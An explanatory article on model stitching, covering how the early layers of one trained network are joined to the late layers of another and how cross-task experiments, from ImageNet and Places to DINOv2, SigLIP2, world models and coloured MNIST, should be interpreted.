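# Model stitching between networks trained on unrelated tasks or datasets

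## What is model stitching, and what was it meant to show?

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. An experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable connector, then measures how accurately the hybrid performs a task. Most of the work so far concerns image classifiers. Many researchers have taken high accuracy as a sign that the two networks learned similar things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) dispute this interpretation in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, citing successful stitching between networks with unrelated training. Much of the dispute is about what the connector can do and which data the experimenter trains it on.

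### Building a stitched network

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. The first layer turns the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a long list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. The numbers a layer puts out for a given input are its activations. A network's "internal representation" of an image usually means its activations at some middle layer. Each layer's output depends on its input and its weights, which training adjusts in many small steps to reduce the error. A frozen weight stays fixed while training changes other weights.

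Stitching combines the early layers of one trained network, the sender A, with the late layers of another, the receiver B. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pick a layer l and cut both networks there. Keep the sender's layers up to and including l, written A≤l, and the receiver's layers after l, written B>l.
2. Insert a small new layer s, the stitch, which turns activations from A≤l into input for B>l.
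3. Freeze everything taken from A and B, and train only s on a set of inputs and labels. These inputs and labels are the stitching task.
4. Measure the accuracy of the whole on inputs from the same task that played no part in the training.

The stitched network is the function B>l ∘ s ∘ A≤l, where ∘ means "applied after". An input passes through the sender's early layers (A≤l), then the stitch (s), then the receiver's late layers (B>l). In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) state the question behind stitching: "can network B achieve its task using the representations of network A?"

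Joining the halves without a stitch does not work. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014), which introduced the method, tried this with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and the hybrid's first guess was wrong more than 99% of the time. This is to be expected, because training starts from random weights. Even if two networks end up detecting the same edges and textures, nothing makes them store the results in the same order, so a stitch is needed to translate between them.

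In a convolutional network, the standard design for images until recently, the activations at a layer form a grid laid over the image. Each position in the grid holds a vector with one number per channel, and each channel corresponds very roughly to one visual feature. The usual stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position, turning the vector v there into Wv + b for a matrix W and a vector b. Such a stitch can reorder, rescale, mix or discard channels, but it can't move information between positions or apply thresholds or other nonlinear steps.

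The stitch is also small. For two layers with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, it has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 adjustable numbers, whereas an affine map connecting every activation in one layer to every activation in the other would have more than four billion. ResNet-18, the convolutional network used in several of these studies, has about eleven million weights. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and keep one vector (a "token") for each, so the equivalent stitch applies the same affine map to every token. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) describe affine stitches as the general consensus because they are expressive enough for a non-trivial translation but add little complexity to the hybrid.

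### Scoring the result

The standard score is the stitching penalty, the error of the stitched network minus the error of the unstitched receiver:

penalty = error(B>l ∘ s ∘ A≤l) − error(B)

If the receiver misclassifies 5% of test images and the stitched network 8%, the penalty is three percentage points. A negative penalty means that the stitched network has a lower error rate than the receiver. The formal definition takes s to be the best stitch in the permitted family, but in practice s is the stitch that training finds, so a large penalty may mean only that training missed a good stitch.

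Two networks are stitch-compatible at a given layer if the stitched network matches a baseline accuracy there, normally the receiver's own. Smith and colleagues require the stitched network to equal or exceed the baseline, while Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, accept a negligible drop.

The score also depends on the direction of stitching. A may stitch well into B while B stitches badly into A, for instance because A's activations retain details that B's have lost. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a claim of similarity therefore requires good stitching in both directions.

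### Three ways to train the stitch

F(x) is the stitched network's output on input x, y is the correct label, B(x) is the unstitched receiver's output, and "mean" is the average over the training inputs. Three objectives are in common use, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes them together.

Hard label matching trains the stitch to get the right answer:

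minimise over s: mean of CE(F(x), y)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With a single correct label, it equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Soft label matching replaces the correct label with the receiver's own output probabilities, including its doubts and its errors:

minimise over s: mean of CE(F(x), B(x))

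Direct matching ignores outputs altogether and compares activations at the cut:

minimise over s: mean of ‖s(A≤l(x)) − B≤l(x)‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, the square root of the summed squared differences. With an affine stitch, minimizing the squared distance is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly without step-by-step training.

Csiszárik and colleagues grouped hard and soft label matching together as "task loss matching" because the two gave highly correlated results. Athanasiadis and colleagues keep them apart because they found cases where the two behave differently. The difference matters a good deal when the networks come from different tasks. In soft label matching, the target is the receiver's own answer for the same input, and in direct matching it is what the receiver's early layers would have produced for that input.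 In hard label matching, the experimenter supplies a label as the target, and any stitch that gets the receiver's late layers to output that label succeeds. Most results cited as evidence of shared representations come from task loss matching, which generally gives higher accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, task loss matching reached nearly perfect relative accuracy, while direct matching did fairly well at many layers and collapsed at several others.

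### The Anna Karenina scenario

Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to know whether two networks with different weights "capture the same visual information". Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made the question much broader. They described two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario every training run ends somewhere of its own, and networks with equally good accuracy have internals that are incompatible with one another. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations, whatever their starting weights, architecture or training objective. (The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is a later relative of this idea.)

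Bansal and colleagues drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. If successful networks share a representation, the early layers of one should plug into another without much loss of accuracy. If better networks have better versions of that representation, plugging a better network's early layers into a weaker network should improve the weaker one.

Their cleanest test of the first prediction paired networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data but different random starting weights. The data came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Across several architectures, including ResNets of different widths and depths and a vision transformer, they could stitch the two networks at every layer with almost no penalty. They called this stitching connectivity and concluded that the two networks had essentially equivalent representations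 despite their different weights.

If the Anna Karenina scenario is true, parts of different networks will be exchangeable. But finding them exchangeable supports the scenario only if networks with dissimilar representations would have failed the same test. Bansal and colleagues called stitching connectivity "not a trivial property" because they believed two networks with very different internals would not have it.

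They kept the stitch weak because a powerful enough connector could learn to turn any representation into any other, and the experiment would then measure the connector. In a control described under the heading "Stitching is not learning", they stitched an untrained network, with random weights, into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, but it was low at the earliest layers, so success there is poor evidence that the sender learned anything.

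The affine stitch was a compromise between plugging one network straight into another, which is too strict, and retraining all the late layers, which is too lenient. A direct connection fails even for two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons. When Bansal and colleagues retrained the late layers, those layers sometimes did as well on top of a random network as on top of a trained one. They also tried slightly larger stitches, letting the convolution draw on neighbourhoods of up to nine by nine positions, but the test error hardly changed.

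The random network is a useful control for one kind of dissimilarity, where the sender has learned nothing, but it does not cover a sender that has learned something else well.

### What can differ in a cross-task experiment

Bansal and colleagues preferred stitching to measures that compare the geometry of activations directly, partly because stitching ignores whatever is irrelevant to the task. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation would greatly change a geometric measure, but a stitch can discard them. They acknowledged that the result of stitching therefore depends on the task. When both networks and the stitch use the same dataset, there is only one task for it to depend on. Mai and colleagues note that the earlier studies they build on used a single dataset in this way. They add that when the stitch is trained on other data, an improvement may come from the stitch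 adapting to the new task. To control for this, they use a self-stitch, in which the same connector joins a network to itself.

When the networks were trained on different tasks, an experiment can vary four things separately: the sender's training task, the receiver's training task, the inputs of the stitching task, and its labels. Published experiments vary these in different combinations.

| Experiment | Sender trained on | Receiver trained on | Stitching inputs | Stitching labels |
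|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, different starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs | the ten classes |
| Bansal and colleagues, coarse labels | CIFAR-10, animal or object | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs | the ten classes |
| Lenc and Vedaldi, scenes to objects | Places (photographs of scenes) | ImageNet | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet classes |
| Smith and colleagues, shifted labels | handwritten digits | the same network | handwritten digits | each digit plus one |
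| Smith and colleagues, colour to digits | plain colour patches | grey handwritten digits | plain colour patches | the colours |

When the stitching task is the receiver's own task, the experiment tests whether the sender's activations contain what the receiver's late layers use for that task. It tests this however the sender was trained. Changing the stitching task's inputs or labels changes what the experiment tests.

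A toy version of the last two rows shows how. Suppose a network distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and we cut it at a layer with just two activations. Every image of a 0 gives about (1, 0) there, every image of a 1 gives about (0, 1), and the late layers output "0" whenever the first number is larger. We then stitch this network to itself.

With the true labels, a stitch that leaves the activations unchanged is already perfect. If the stitch succeeds, the sender's activations encode the digit's identity in a form that the late layers can use.

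If the images stay the same but the labels are swapped, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 0 is "1", the stitch that changes nothing gets every image wrong. A stitch that exchanges the two numbers gets every image right, because it gives the late layers, for each picture of a 0, the activations that normally go with a 1. This success means that an affine map can exchange two groups of points. It is not evidence that the sender and receiver represent a 0 alike, since the hybrid works only by treating 0s as 1s. Neither soft label nor direct matching uses the labels, so in this example both would leave the activations unchanged and score zero. Smith and colleagues ran the ten-digit version of the label swap, and the stitch reached the baseline in the later layers.

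Finally, the images can be replaced too. The sender could be a network that outputs (1, 0) for red patches and (0, 1) for green ones, with the experimenter counting red as "0" and green as "1". A stitch that passes these outputs on unchanged again gives perfect accuracy, although no input contains a digit. This success shows that the sender separates red from green and that the receiver's late layers can produce both of their outputs. It does not depend on whether the two networks have anything in common in how they represent digits or colours.

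The baseline also becomes awkward here. A digit classifier can name colours only at chance accuracy, and almost any stitched network would beat that. For most of their harder cross-task experiments, Smith and colleagues therefore compare the hybrid's accuracy with the receiver's accuracy on its own task. This baseline is harder to beat, but the penalty is then the difference between errors on two different tasks.

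Almudévar and Ortega formally define functional similarity only with respect to a task Y and, in the practical version, a family of permitted stitches. Two representations that are similar for a fine-grained task are also similar for any coarser version of it, but the reverse is not guaranteed. For example, similarity for all ten CIFAR-10 classes implies similarity for "animal or object". They also prove that a perfect stitch exists exactly when the sender's activations contain all the information about Y that the receiver's activations contain. The proof assumes no restriction on the stitch and that the receiver's late layers are the best possible predictor of Y from the receiver's own activations. A well-trained digit classifier roughly meets the second assumption when Y is the digit. If Y is instead the digit plus one, the same classifier is wrong almost every time, and the theorem can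 no longer be used to infer shared information from a good stitch.

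## How well do networks trained on related tasks stitch together?

The mildest cross-task experiments change only the sender's training. The stitching task is still the receiver's own, so a good stitch shows that the sender's activations contain the information the receiver's late layers need. Researchers have run these experiments since 2014, mostly on photographs. In convolutional networks, the early layers of a network trained for another visual task usually work about as well as the receiver's own, but its later layers work less well. Newer experiments on large transformers don't fit this pattern well, partly because the stitch is harder to train.

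### From scenes to objects

Lenc and Vedaldi included a cross-dataset test in the paper that introduced stitching. Their receiver was AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers followed by three other layers. Without stitching, its top prediction is wrong for 43% of ImageNet test images. They cut AlexNet after each convolutional layer and replaced the layers before the cut with those from each of three senders of almost the same design. One sender was trained on ImageNet, one on Places, a dataset labelled by type of scene, and one on a mixture of the two. They trained every stitch by hard label matching on ImageNet.

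| Cut after convolutional layer | Error, ImageNet sender | Error, mixed sender | Error, Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

The ImageNet sender is the control. Even with the same training data, it loses seven percentage points when the cut is after layer 5, so about 15 of the 22 points that the Places sender loses there come from its different training. After layer 2, the two senders differ by only one point. The mixed sender is never more than three points behind the ImageNet sender, so training on scenes does little harm as long as the sender is also trained on ImageNet.

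The hybrid's 65% error is well below the 99.9% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. It names the right object for about a third of the images, using activations from the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scene labels. This is less surprising given that the objects in a photograph are good clues to the kind of place it shows. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes and the fifth is more specific to the task.

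In an extended journal version from 2018, Lenc and Vedaldi distinguished their method from transfer learning research, where part of a network is retrained for a new task, which changes its features. They also compared more architectures and found that the spatial resolution of the activations is one predictor of whether two layers are compatible. A drop in performance when stitching networks of different designs may therefore be due as much to differences in resolution as to differences in what the networks learned.

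### Changing only the labels

Places and ImageNet differ in both their pictures and their labels. Bansal and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by training every network on the same CIFAR-10 photographs and changing only the sender's labels. The receiver was a ResNet-18 trained normally on the ten classes.

Bansal and colleagues trained one sender to distinguish animals from objects, a task that doesn't reward telling a cat from a dog. They trained three more on the ten classes after replacing 10%, 50% or all of the labels with random ones. They then stitched each sender into the standard ten-class receiver.

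For every sender except the one trained on entirely random labels, the first half of the layers worked as well as the receiver's own. The animal-or-object sender is the most informative case, because the hybrid has to sort ten classes using distinctions that this sender's labels never contained. The first half of the sender's layers evidently preserves those distinctions. Its later layers are worse substitutes, as one would expect, since they only have to separate two classes.

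The 50% result is less surprising given that the correct label is still by far the most common one for any kind of picture. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten classes, one in ten of them is correct by chance, so about 55% of the training images have the correct label and each wrong class gets only about 5%. With 100% random labels there is no such regularity, and the network can only fit its training set by memorizing individual images. Its early layers were noticeably poorer substitutes.

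Networks trained without labels can stitch well to a supervised network if their training makes them learn about the images in some other way. Bansal and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks trained by self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO), which use no labels and broadly reward a network for giving similar outputs to different crops of one photograph. With a simple classifier on top, the SwAV and DINO networks are about 75% accurate on ImageNet, the same as the supervised receiver, and the SimCLR network is 68.8% accurate. All three stitched into the receiver at every layer, with penalties of up to about five points. In a smaller CIFAR-10 experiment with SimCLR, stitching worked in both directions and the penalty never exceeded three points. Two supervised networks with different starting weights had penalties in the same range.

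So a sender trained without labels does well even in its late layers, while one trained on two coarse labels does not, probably because their training lets them discard different information. A self-supervised network has to keep photographs distinguishable from one another, which preserves most of the information a ten-class or thousand-class receiver could use. The animal-or-object network can drop the difference between a cat and a dog at any point before its output, and it seems to do so in its later layers.

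CKA, which compares the geometry of two sets of activations on a scale from 0 to 1, gave more mixed results for the SimCLR pair, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. Bansal and colleagues took this to mean that the two networks differ only in ways that don't matter for classification. That may be right, but we would also expect these results if stitching were a more forgiving test than CKA.

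In these experiments, differences in the training images mattered little when the task stayed the same. Pairs of CIFAR-10 networks trained on separate sets of photographs, with no images in common, stitched about as well as pairs that shared a training set. The vision transformers were trained on five million CIFAR-10-style images from an image generator, and they still stitched at every layer when the stitching task used the real photographs.

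### From everyday photographs to faces

In an appendix, Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks trained on less closely related tasks. The sender was an ImageNet classifier, and the receiver was trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the person is smiling or wears glasses. Both networks used the Inception V1 architecture, a convolutional network with nine main blocks labelled 3a to 5b.

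Relative accuracy, the hybrid's accuracy as a percentage of the unstitched receiver's, was 99.77% at block 3a and fell steadily to 97.02% at block 5b, just below the output. A network trained on a thousand kinds of object thus appears to be an almost perfect replacement for most of a face network.

But these scores have a high floor, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out themselves. Few of the celebrities are bald, so a network that always answers "not bald" is nearly always right. Giving the commoner answer for each of the 40 attributes, without looking at the picture, is 80.5% accurate. The receiver is 91.86% accurate, so blind guessing already has a relative accuracy of 87.63%. The useful figure is how much of the remaining distance the hybrid covers:

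share of the gain over guessing = (relative accuracy − 87.63) / (100 − 87.63)

This is (97.02 − 87.63) / 12.37, or about 76%, at block 5b and about 98% at block 3a. The table shows the same correction for other blocks and for two comparisons from the same appendix.

| Cut after block | Relative accuracy, ImageNet sender | Share of gain, ImageNet sender | Share of gain, ImageNet sender with direct matching | Share of gain, CelebA sender |
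|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 99.77% | 98% | 82% | 99% |
| 4a | 99.41% | 95% | 82% | 99% |
| 4d | 98.42% | 87% | 47% | 99% |
| 5b | 97.02% | 76% | 64% | 101% |

The three-point loss is therefore about a quarter of what the receiver had learned beyond guessing. The hybrid at 5b gets about 10.9% of the answers wrong, a third more than the receiver's 8.1%. A second CelebA network loses nothing at the same blocks, so cutting deep doesn't cause the decline by itself. Because the scores average over 40 attributes, the 76% could come from an even loss on all of them or the complete loss of a few rare ones.

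Direct matching uses the affine map that brings the sender's activations closest to the receiver's. At block 4d it keeps less than half of the gain, while the map trained on the receiver's outputs keeps 87%. The better-scoring map must therefore give the receiver activations that are, on average, further from its normal ones. For two CelebA networks, direct matching keeps at least 90% of the gain at every block. So between ImageNet and CelebA, stitching reaches high accuracy at the middle blocks by producing activations that the receiver's late layers can use, even though an affine map can't make them very similar to the ones those layers normally get.

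### Large vision models and the two-stage recipe

All these networks are small by current standards, and most of the pairs share a training set or at least a style of training. In March 2026, Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 and SigLIP2, general-purpose vision transformers that differ in both. DINOv2 was trained without labels on about 142 million images, while SigLIP2 was trained mainly to match images to their captions, and both have 24 layers. Most of the tests used 14,260 training and 1,612 test images from fMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 categories of land use, such as ports and airfields.

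Neither model has an output for land use, so the experimenters froze each model and trained a linear classifier on top of it using fMoW. This gives a baseline of 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. The stitch also differed from those in the older work. It was a small two-layer network applied to each token separately, with a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) between the layers.

Hard label matching, the usual method, gave low accuracy at shallow cuts. With DINOv2 as sender, SigLIP2 as receiver and a cut after layer 2, accuracy was 25.1%, less than half of the receiver's baseline. Mai and colleagues suspected that the training was the cause, rather than incompatibility between the two models' early layers. The error signal from the classifier has to pass back through 22 frozen layers before it reaches the stitch, which starts from random weights.

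Direct matching brought the activations at the cut very close to the receiver's, but the activations at the last layer still differed substantially, especially for shallow cuts. Small mismatches probably grow as they pass through the frozen layers.

Their remedy has two stages. The first, final feature matching, trains the stitch so that the hybrid reproduces the receiver's activations at the end of the network:

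minimise over s: mean of ‖F′(x) − B′(x)‖²

Here F′(x) is the hybrid's activations at its last layer before the classifier, and B′(x) is the unstitched receiver's activations at the same layer. This stage needs images but no labels. The second stage takes the resulting stitch and trains it further with hard label matching. At layer 2, accuracy rose from 25.1% to 51.7%.

| DINOv2 into SigLIP2, cut after layer | Labels alone | Final feature matching, then only a linear classifier | Both stages |
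|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.1% | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 53.1% | 59.8% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| 14 | 62.3% | 51.0% | 68.0% |
| 18 | 68.6% | 55.7% | 72.0% |
| 22 | 68.6% | 54.7% | 71.8% |

(For the two-stage result at layer 6, the paper's tables give 59.8% in some places and 55.8% in others.)

The jump at layer 2 shows that a good stitch existed but training on labels alone failed to find it. Any earlier report of a large penalty from label training could reflect the same failure, particularly in deep networks.

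The middle column is probably the paper's best evidence about compatibility. There the stitch is trained without land-use labels, and at every depth the hybrid scores between 51.0% and 56.1%, close to SigLIP2's own 53.5%. Adding labels in the second stage makes almost no difference at layer 2 but adds 17 points at layer 22, where the stitch looks more like it is learning to classify satellite images than translating between the two models.

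The nonlinear step matters too. When Mai and colleagues replaced the two-layer stitch with a linear one, accuracy at layer 2 dropped from 51.7% to 26.1% for DINOv2 into SigLIP2, but only from 53.8% to 50.3% for SigLIP2 into DINOv2. From layer 10 onwards, the two kinds of stitch differed by no more than about four points in either direction. So the early layers of DINOv2 can replace those of SigLIP2, but apparently not through a linear map like those Bansal and Csiszárik used.

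### What the self-stitch control rules out

With both stages, the hybrids beat either model's baseline by a wide margin at deep cuts. To find out how much of this gain came from the stitch itself, Mai and colleagues gave each model a self-stitch of the same design, at the same layer and trained on the same data. At layer 22, the self-stitch raised DINOv2's accuracy from 46.7% to 69.9% and SigLIP2's from 53.5% to 68.9%.

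Most of the apparent benefit of combining the models therefore comes from giving one of them an extra trainable layer and some labelled satellite images. The hybrids score 71.8% for DINOv2 into SigLIP2 and 72.2% for the reverse, two or three points above the self-stitches. With 1,612 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the margin is real but small, assuming the training runs are typical.

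In the paper's counts of individual predictions, the SigLIP2-into-DINOv2 hybrid got 163 test images right that DINOv2's self-stitch got wrong, and 126 wrong that the self-stitch got right, a net gain of 37. The hybrid was right on 47 images that both self-stitches got wrong and wrong on 40 that both got right, so most of the net gain came from the 313 images that exactly one self-stitch got right. The hybrid got 194 of those right.

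Mai and colleagues got similar results when classifying butterfly and moth species, classifying aircraft models and labelling every pixel in a scene, though the margins varied widely. At layer 6 on the species task, the better hybrid scored 86.3% and the better self-stitch 71.2%, while on aircraft a few hybrids fell slightly behind the self-stitches. They conclude that stitching can combine complementary strengths of the two models.

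The self-stitch rules out the explanation that the hybrid's performance comes entirely from the extra layer and the new data, but it doesn't establish that the two models represent land use in the same way. If anything, a hybrid that beats both self-stitches is evidence that their representations differ, because the sender must be supplying something that the receiver's own early layers don't supply in as usable a form. The result shows only that the models are compatible enough for the receiver to benefit from what the sender supplies.

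Self-stitches can also lose accuracy at shallow cuts. At layer 6, the DINOv2 self-stitch scored 41.5%, five points below DINOv2 with no stitch. A stitch that copied its input would have lost nothing, so either training failed to find such a stitch or the two-layer design made copying difficult. In both cases, any accuracy lost by stitching different models at that depth would partly reflect the same problem.

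They also trained stitches by final feature matching on 1.1 million general images, then tested them on fMoW, training only a new linear classifier. At layer 22, the general stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 scored 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for one trained on fMoW's satellite images. On the species task, the general stitches did as well or better. Task adaptation is a less likely explanation when a stitch works on images it wasn't trained on, but layer 22 is only two layers from the end, and the result may not hold for stitches at earlier layers.

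When one model was weaker, accuracy depended on which model was the sender. CLIP, an older model trained on images and captions, has almost the same fMoW baseline as DINOv2. With CLIP as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, stitching at layer 22 gave 64.0% accuracy, well below DINOv2's self-stitch. With the roles reversed, accuracy was 71.9%, eleven points above CLIP's self-stitch. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards information that no receiver can restore, while a weak receiver can still make good use of a rich sender's features. This fits the animal-or-object result on CIFAR-10, where the problem was in the sender's late layers.

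### World models

Classification is an easy test for a stitched network, which only has to produce one correct label per image. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues applied stitching to planning. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, so a planning program can compare actions before taking any.

Each world model has two parts. A frozen vision network, the encoder, turns a camera image into features. A six-layer transformer, the predictor, takes the features of recent images together with an action and predicts the features of the next image. The predictors were all trained on the same simulated environments with the same goal, but on features from different encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP (the predecessor of SigLIP2) or MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The sender and receiver therefore share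 a task but differ in how their input images are encoded.

Li and colleagues used a two-layer network to join the early layers of one predictor to the late layers of another. They trained a second two-layer network after the last layer to convert the output into the right kind of features. The planner then tried sequences of actions on the hybrid and chose the one whose predicted end state was closest to the goal. Each prediction became the input for the next, so errors could build up. The table gives the share of planning problems solved in two navigation tasks.

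| World model | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unstitched | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP, unstitched | 100% | 86% |
| MAE, unstitched | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 layer 1, SigLIP layers 2–6 | 86% | 30% |
| DINOv2 layers 1–2, SigLIP layers 3–6 | 86% | 38% |
| DINOv2 layers 1–3, SigLIP layers 4–6 | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP layers 1–3, DINOv2 layers 4–6 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 layers 1–3, MAE layers 4–6 | 84% | 42% |
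| SigLIP layers 1–3, MAE layers 4–6 | 88% | 50% |
| MAE layers 1–3, DINOv2 layers 4–6 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE layers 1–3, SigLIP layers 4–6 | 72% | 0% |

PointMaze is fairly easy, and every hybrid succeeds in most trials. Wall is harder, and even the best pairs score about 25 points below the unstitched receiver. By the standard of the image experiments, only SigLIP into MAE would arguably count as stitch-compatible on Wall. All the figures are multiples of 2%, so each probably comes from fifty trials, and differences of a few points mean little.

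Li and colleagues present the results more favourably by dividing each hybrid's success rate by the product of the two unstitched networks' rates. Both rates are below one on Wall, so their product is lower than either, and the score is higher than it would be if they divided by either rate alone. SigLIP into MAE solves 50% of the Wall problems, fewer than either unstitched network, but its score is 0.50 / (0.86 × 0.56), or about 1.04. DINOv2 into SigLIP scores 0.80 with a penalty of 24 points.

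Li and colleagues attribute the collapse of the MAE senders on Wall mainly to MAE being a weaker planner there, since the adapter can't supply information that the sender lacks. This can't be the full explanation, because the first three layers of the MAE predictor contain enough information for its own late layers to solve 56% of the problems, but with DINOv2's late layers on top the figure is 2%. The hybrid therefore fails to use some of the information available to it. The two predictors might arrange that information too differently for a small adapter, or training might have missed an adapter that works, as it did for the satellite images. A self-stitch would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the eight combinations don't include one.

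### What the depth of the cut tells us

In all the convolutional experiments, a sender trained on a related task is nearly interchangeable with the receiver at shallow cuts and less so at deep ones. The common explanation is that early layers detect edges, curves and textures that almost any visual task needs, and later layers combine them into whatever the labels require. Features that take little data to learn are good candidates for general ones, so another result from Bansal and colleagues supports this explanation. Senders trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images were about equally good in their first few layers, and the number of images made the most difference in the middle of the network. When the researchers trained about half of the layers, at the two ends of a network, on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full set of 50,000, accuracy fell by only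 two or three points.

The very first layers, though, may transfer simply because they have not yet lost much of the image. That would also explain the low penalty of an untrained sender at the same depth. The 43% error of all three senders at AlexNet's first layer could reflect either general features or intact information, and stitching results don't distinguish between the two. The middle layers, however, are good evidence that training on a crude task builds something useful for a finer one. An untrained sender is a poor substitute there, while one trained only to distinguish animals from objects still works.

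In the large transformers, accuracy rises with the depth of the cut. Mai and colleagues hypothesize that early layers hold features specific to each model's training and deep layers hold more transferable ones, the reverse of what Lenc and Vedaldi proposed. Their own controls make this doubtful. Accuracy also rises with depth when a network is stitched to itself, from 41.5% at layer 6 to 69.9% at layer 22 for DINOv2, and incompatibility between networks can't explain that. When the stitch is trained by final feature matching, without labels, accuracy hardly changes with depth. Most of the rise therefore seems to reflect how easily a stitch at each layer can learn the new task.

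The world models also do better with a later cut on Wall, probably because of their input. Two image classifiers both start from pixels, so a shallow cut joins them near their shared input, whereas the predictors start from the features of different encoders and so differ most in their early layers. If so, "early layers are general" means only that networks that receive the same kind of raw input stay interchangeable for several layers, until training leads them to discard different information.

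Good stitching at late layers is a separate case, because activations in those layers of a classifier are already clustered by class, and a stitch may succeed by mapping one network's clusters onto another's.

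## Can a network that reads colour be stitched to one that reads shape?

Two networks can both identify birds correctly, one by shape and the other by plumage. Smith and colleagues count these as different because they define similarity by cues, the input patterns a network uses to decide. Their experiments test whether stitching distinguishes such networks. An earlier workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Smith and Marcu, 2024), argued that it does not.

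The difference matters in practice because of shortcut learning, where a network relies on a pattern that predicts the label in its training data but not elsewhere. A network that has learned a shortcut can do as well as one that hasn't on test images from the same source, then fail in use. It is hard to tell which cues a network has learned from natural photographs, so Smith and colleagues made images with two known cues, colour and shape.

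### Coloured digits

They started from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They made the strokes white and filled the background with one of ten colours. The shade varies slightly between images, so a network can't succeed by memorizing exact pixel values. They made four datasets this way.

| Dataset | Image | Label | What predicts the label |
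|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | digit on the colour assigned to that digit | the digit | shape and colour |
| Digit | digit on a random colour | the digit | shape |
| Colour | digit on a random colour | the colour | colour |
| Colour-Only | plain patch of colour, no digit | the colour | colour |

Each network is named after its training set. In the Digit set, colour does not help to classify the images. The Colour set's images contain shapes, but the shapes do not help to classify them, and the Colour-Only set's images contain no shapes. In the Correlated set, either colour or shape is enough to classify an image, and Smith and colleagues expected a network trained on this set to rely mostly on colour.

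Correlated represents the dataset a researcher actually has, which contains a shortcut the researcher may not know about. The other datasets are used to train networks with a known preference, each standing in for a network that training on Correlated could have produced. Every network should therefore also do well on Correlated images. According to the paper's main text, they all score above 98%, but the averages in its appendix are 1.000 for Colour, 0.999 for Correlated, 0.978 for Digit and only 0.686 for Colour-Only. The Colour-Only network probably does badly because it was trained only on plain patches and has never seen white strokes. The Colour network is therefore the better stand-in for a successful network that took the shortcut.

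The main experiments use ResNet-18. The stitch is a 1×1 convolution with batch normalization before and after it, as in Bansal and colleagues. Batch normalization rescales each channel to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. In a trained network this is a fixed affine step, so the whole stitch is still affine. ResNet-18 has four groups of layers, called residual blocks, between its first convolution and its final linear classifier. Smith and colleagues joined networks at five points, one before each block and one before the classifier. The part taken from the sender ranges from just one convolution and a pooling step at the first point to everything except the classifier at the last.

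### When both cues predict the label

In the first experiment, Smith and colleagues used the Digit network as the receiver and trained and tested the stitch on Correlated images. The unstitched receiver had an accuracy of 0.978, or about 220 mistakes in 10,000 images. With either a Colour or a Colour-Only sender joined before the first block, accuracy rose to 0.999, or about ten mistakes. The stitched networks also beat the unstitched receiver at the four deeper joining points, where the sender supplies more of the network.

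By the usual criterion, a network that learned to read colour is therefore stitch-compatible at every layer tested with one that learned to read shape.

It is less clear which cue the hybrid uses, but its accuracy suggests colour. The Digit network, which reads shapes, gets about one image in 45 wrong. The Colour network reads the backgrounds almost perfectly, and the hybrid's error rate is much closer to the Colour network's. Extra training could also explain some of the hybrid's gain over the Digit network, since Smith and colleagues trained the original networks for only four passes through the data and the stitch for another ten.

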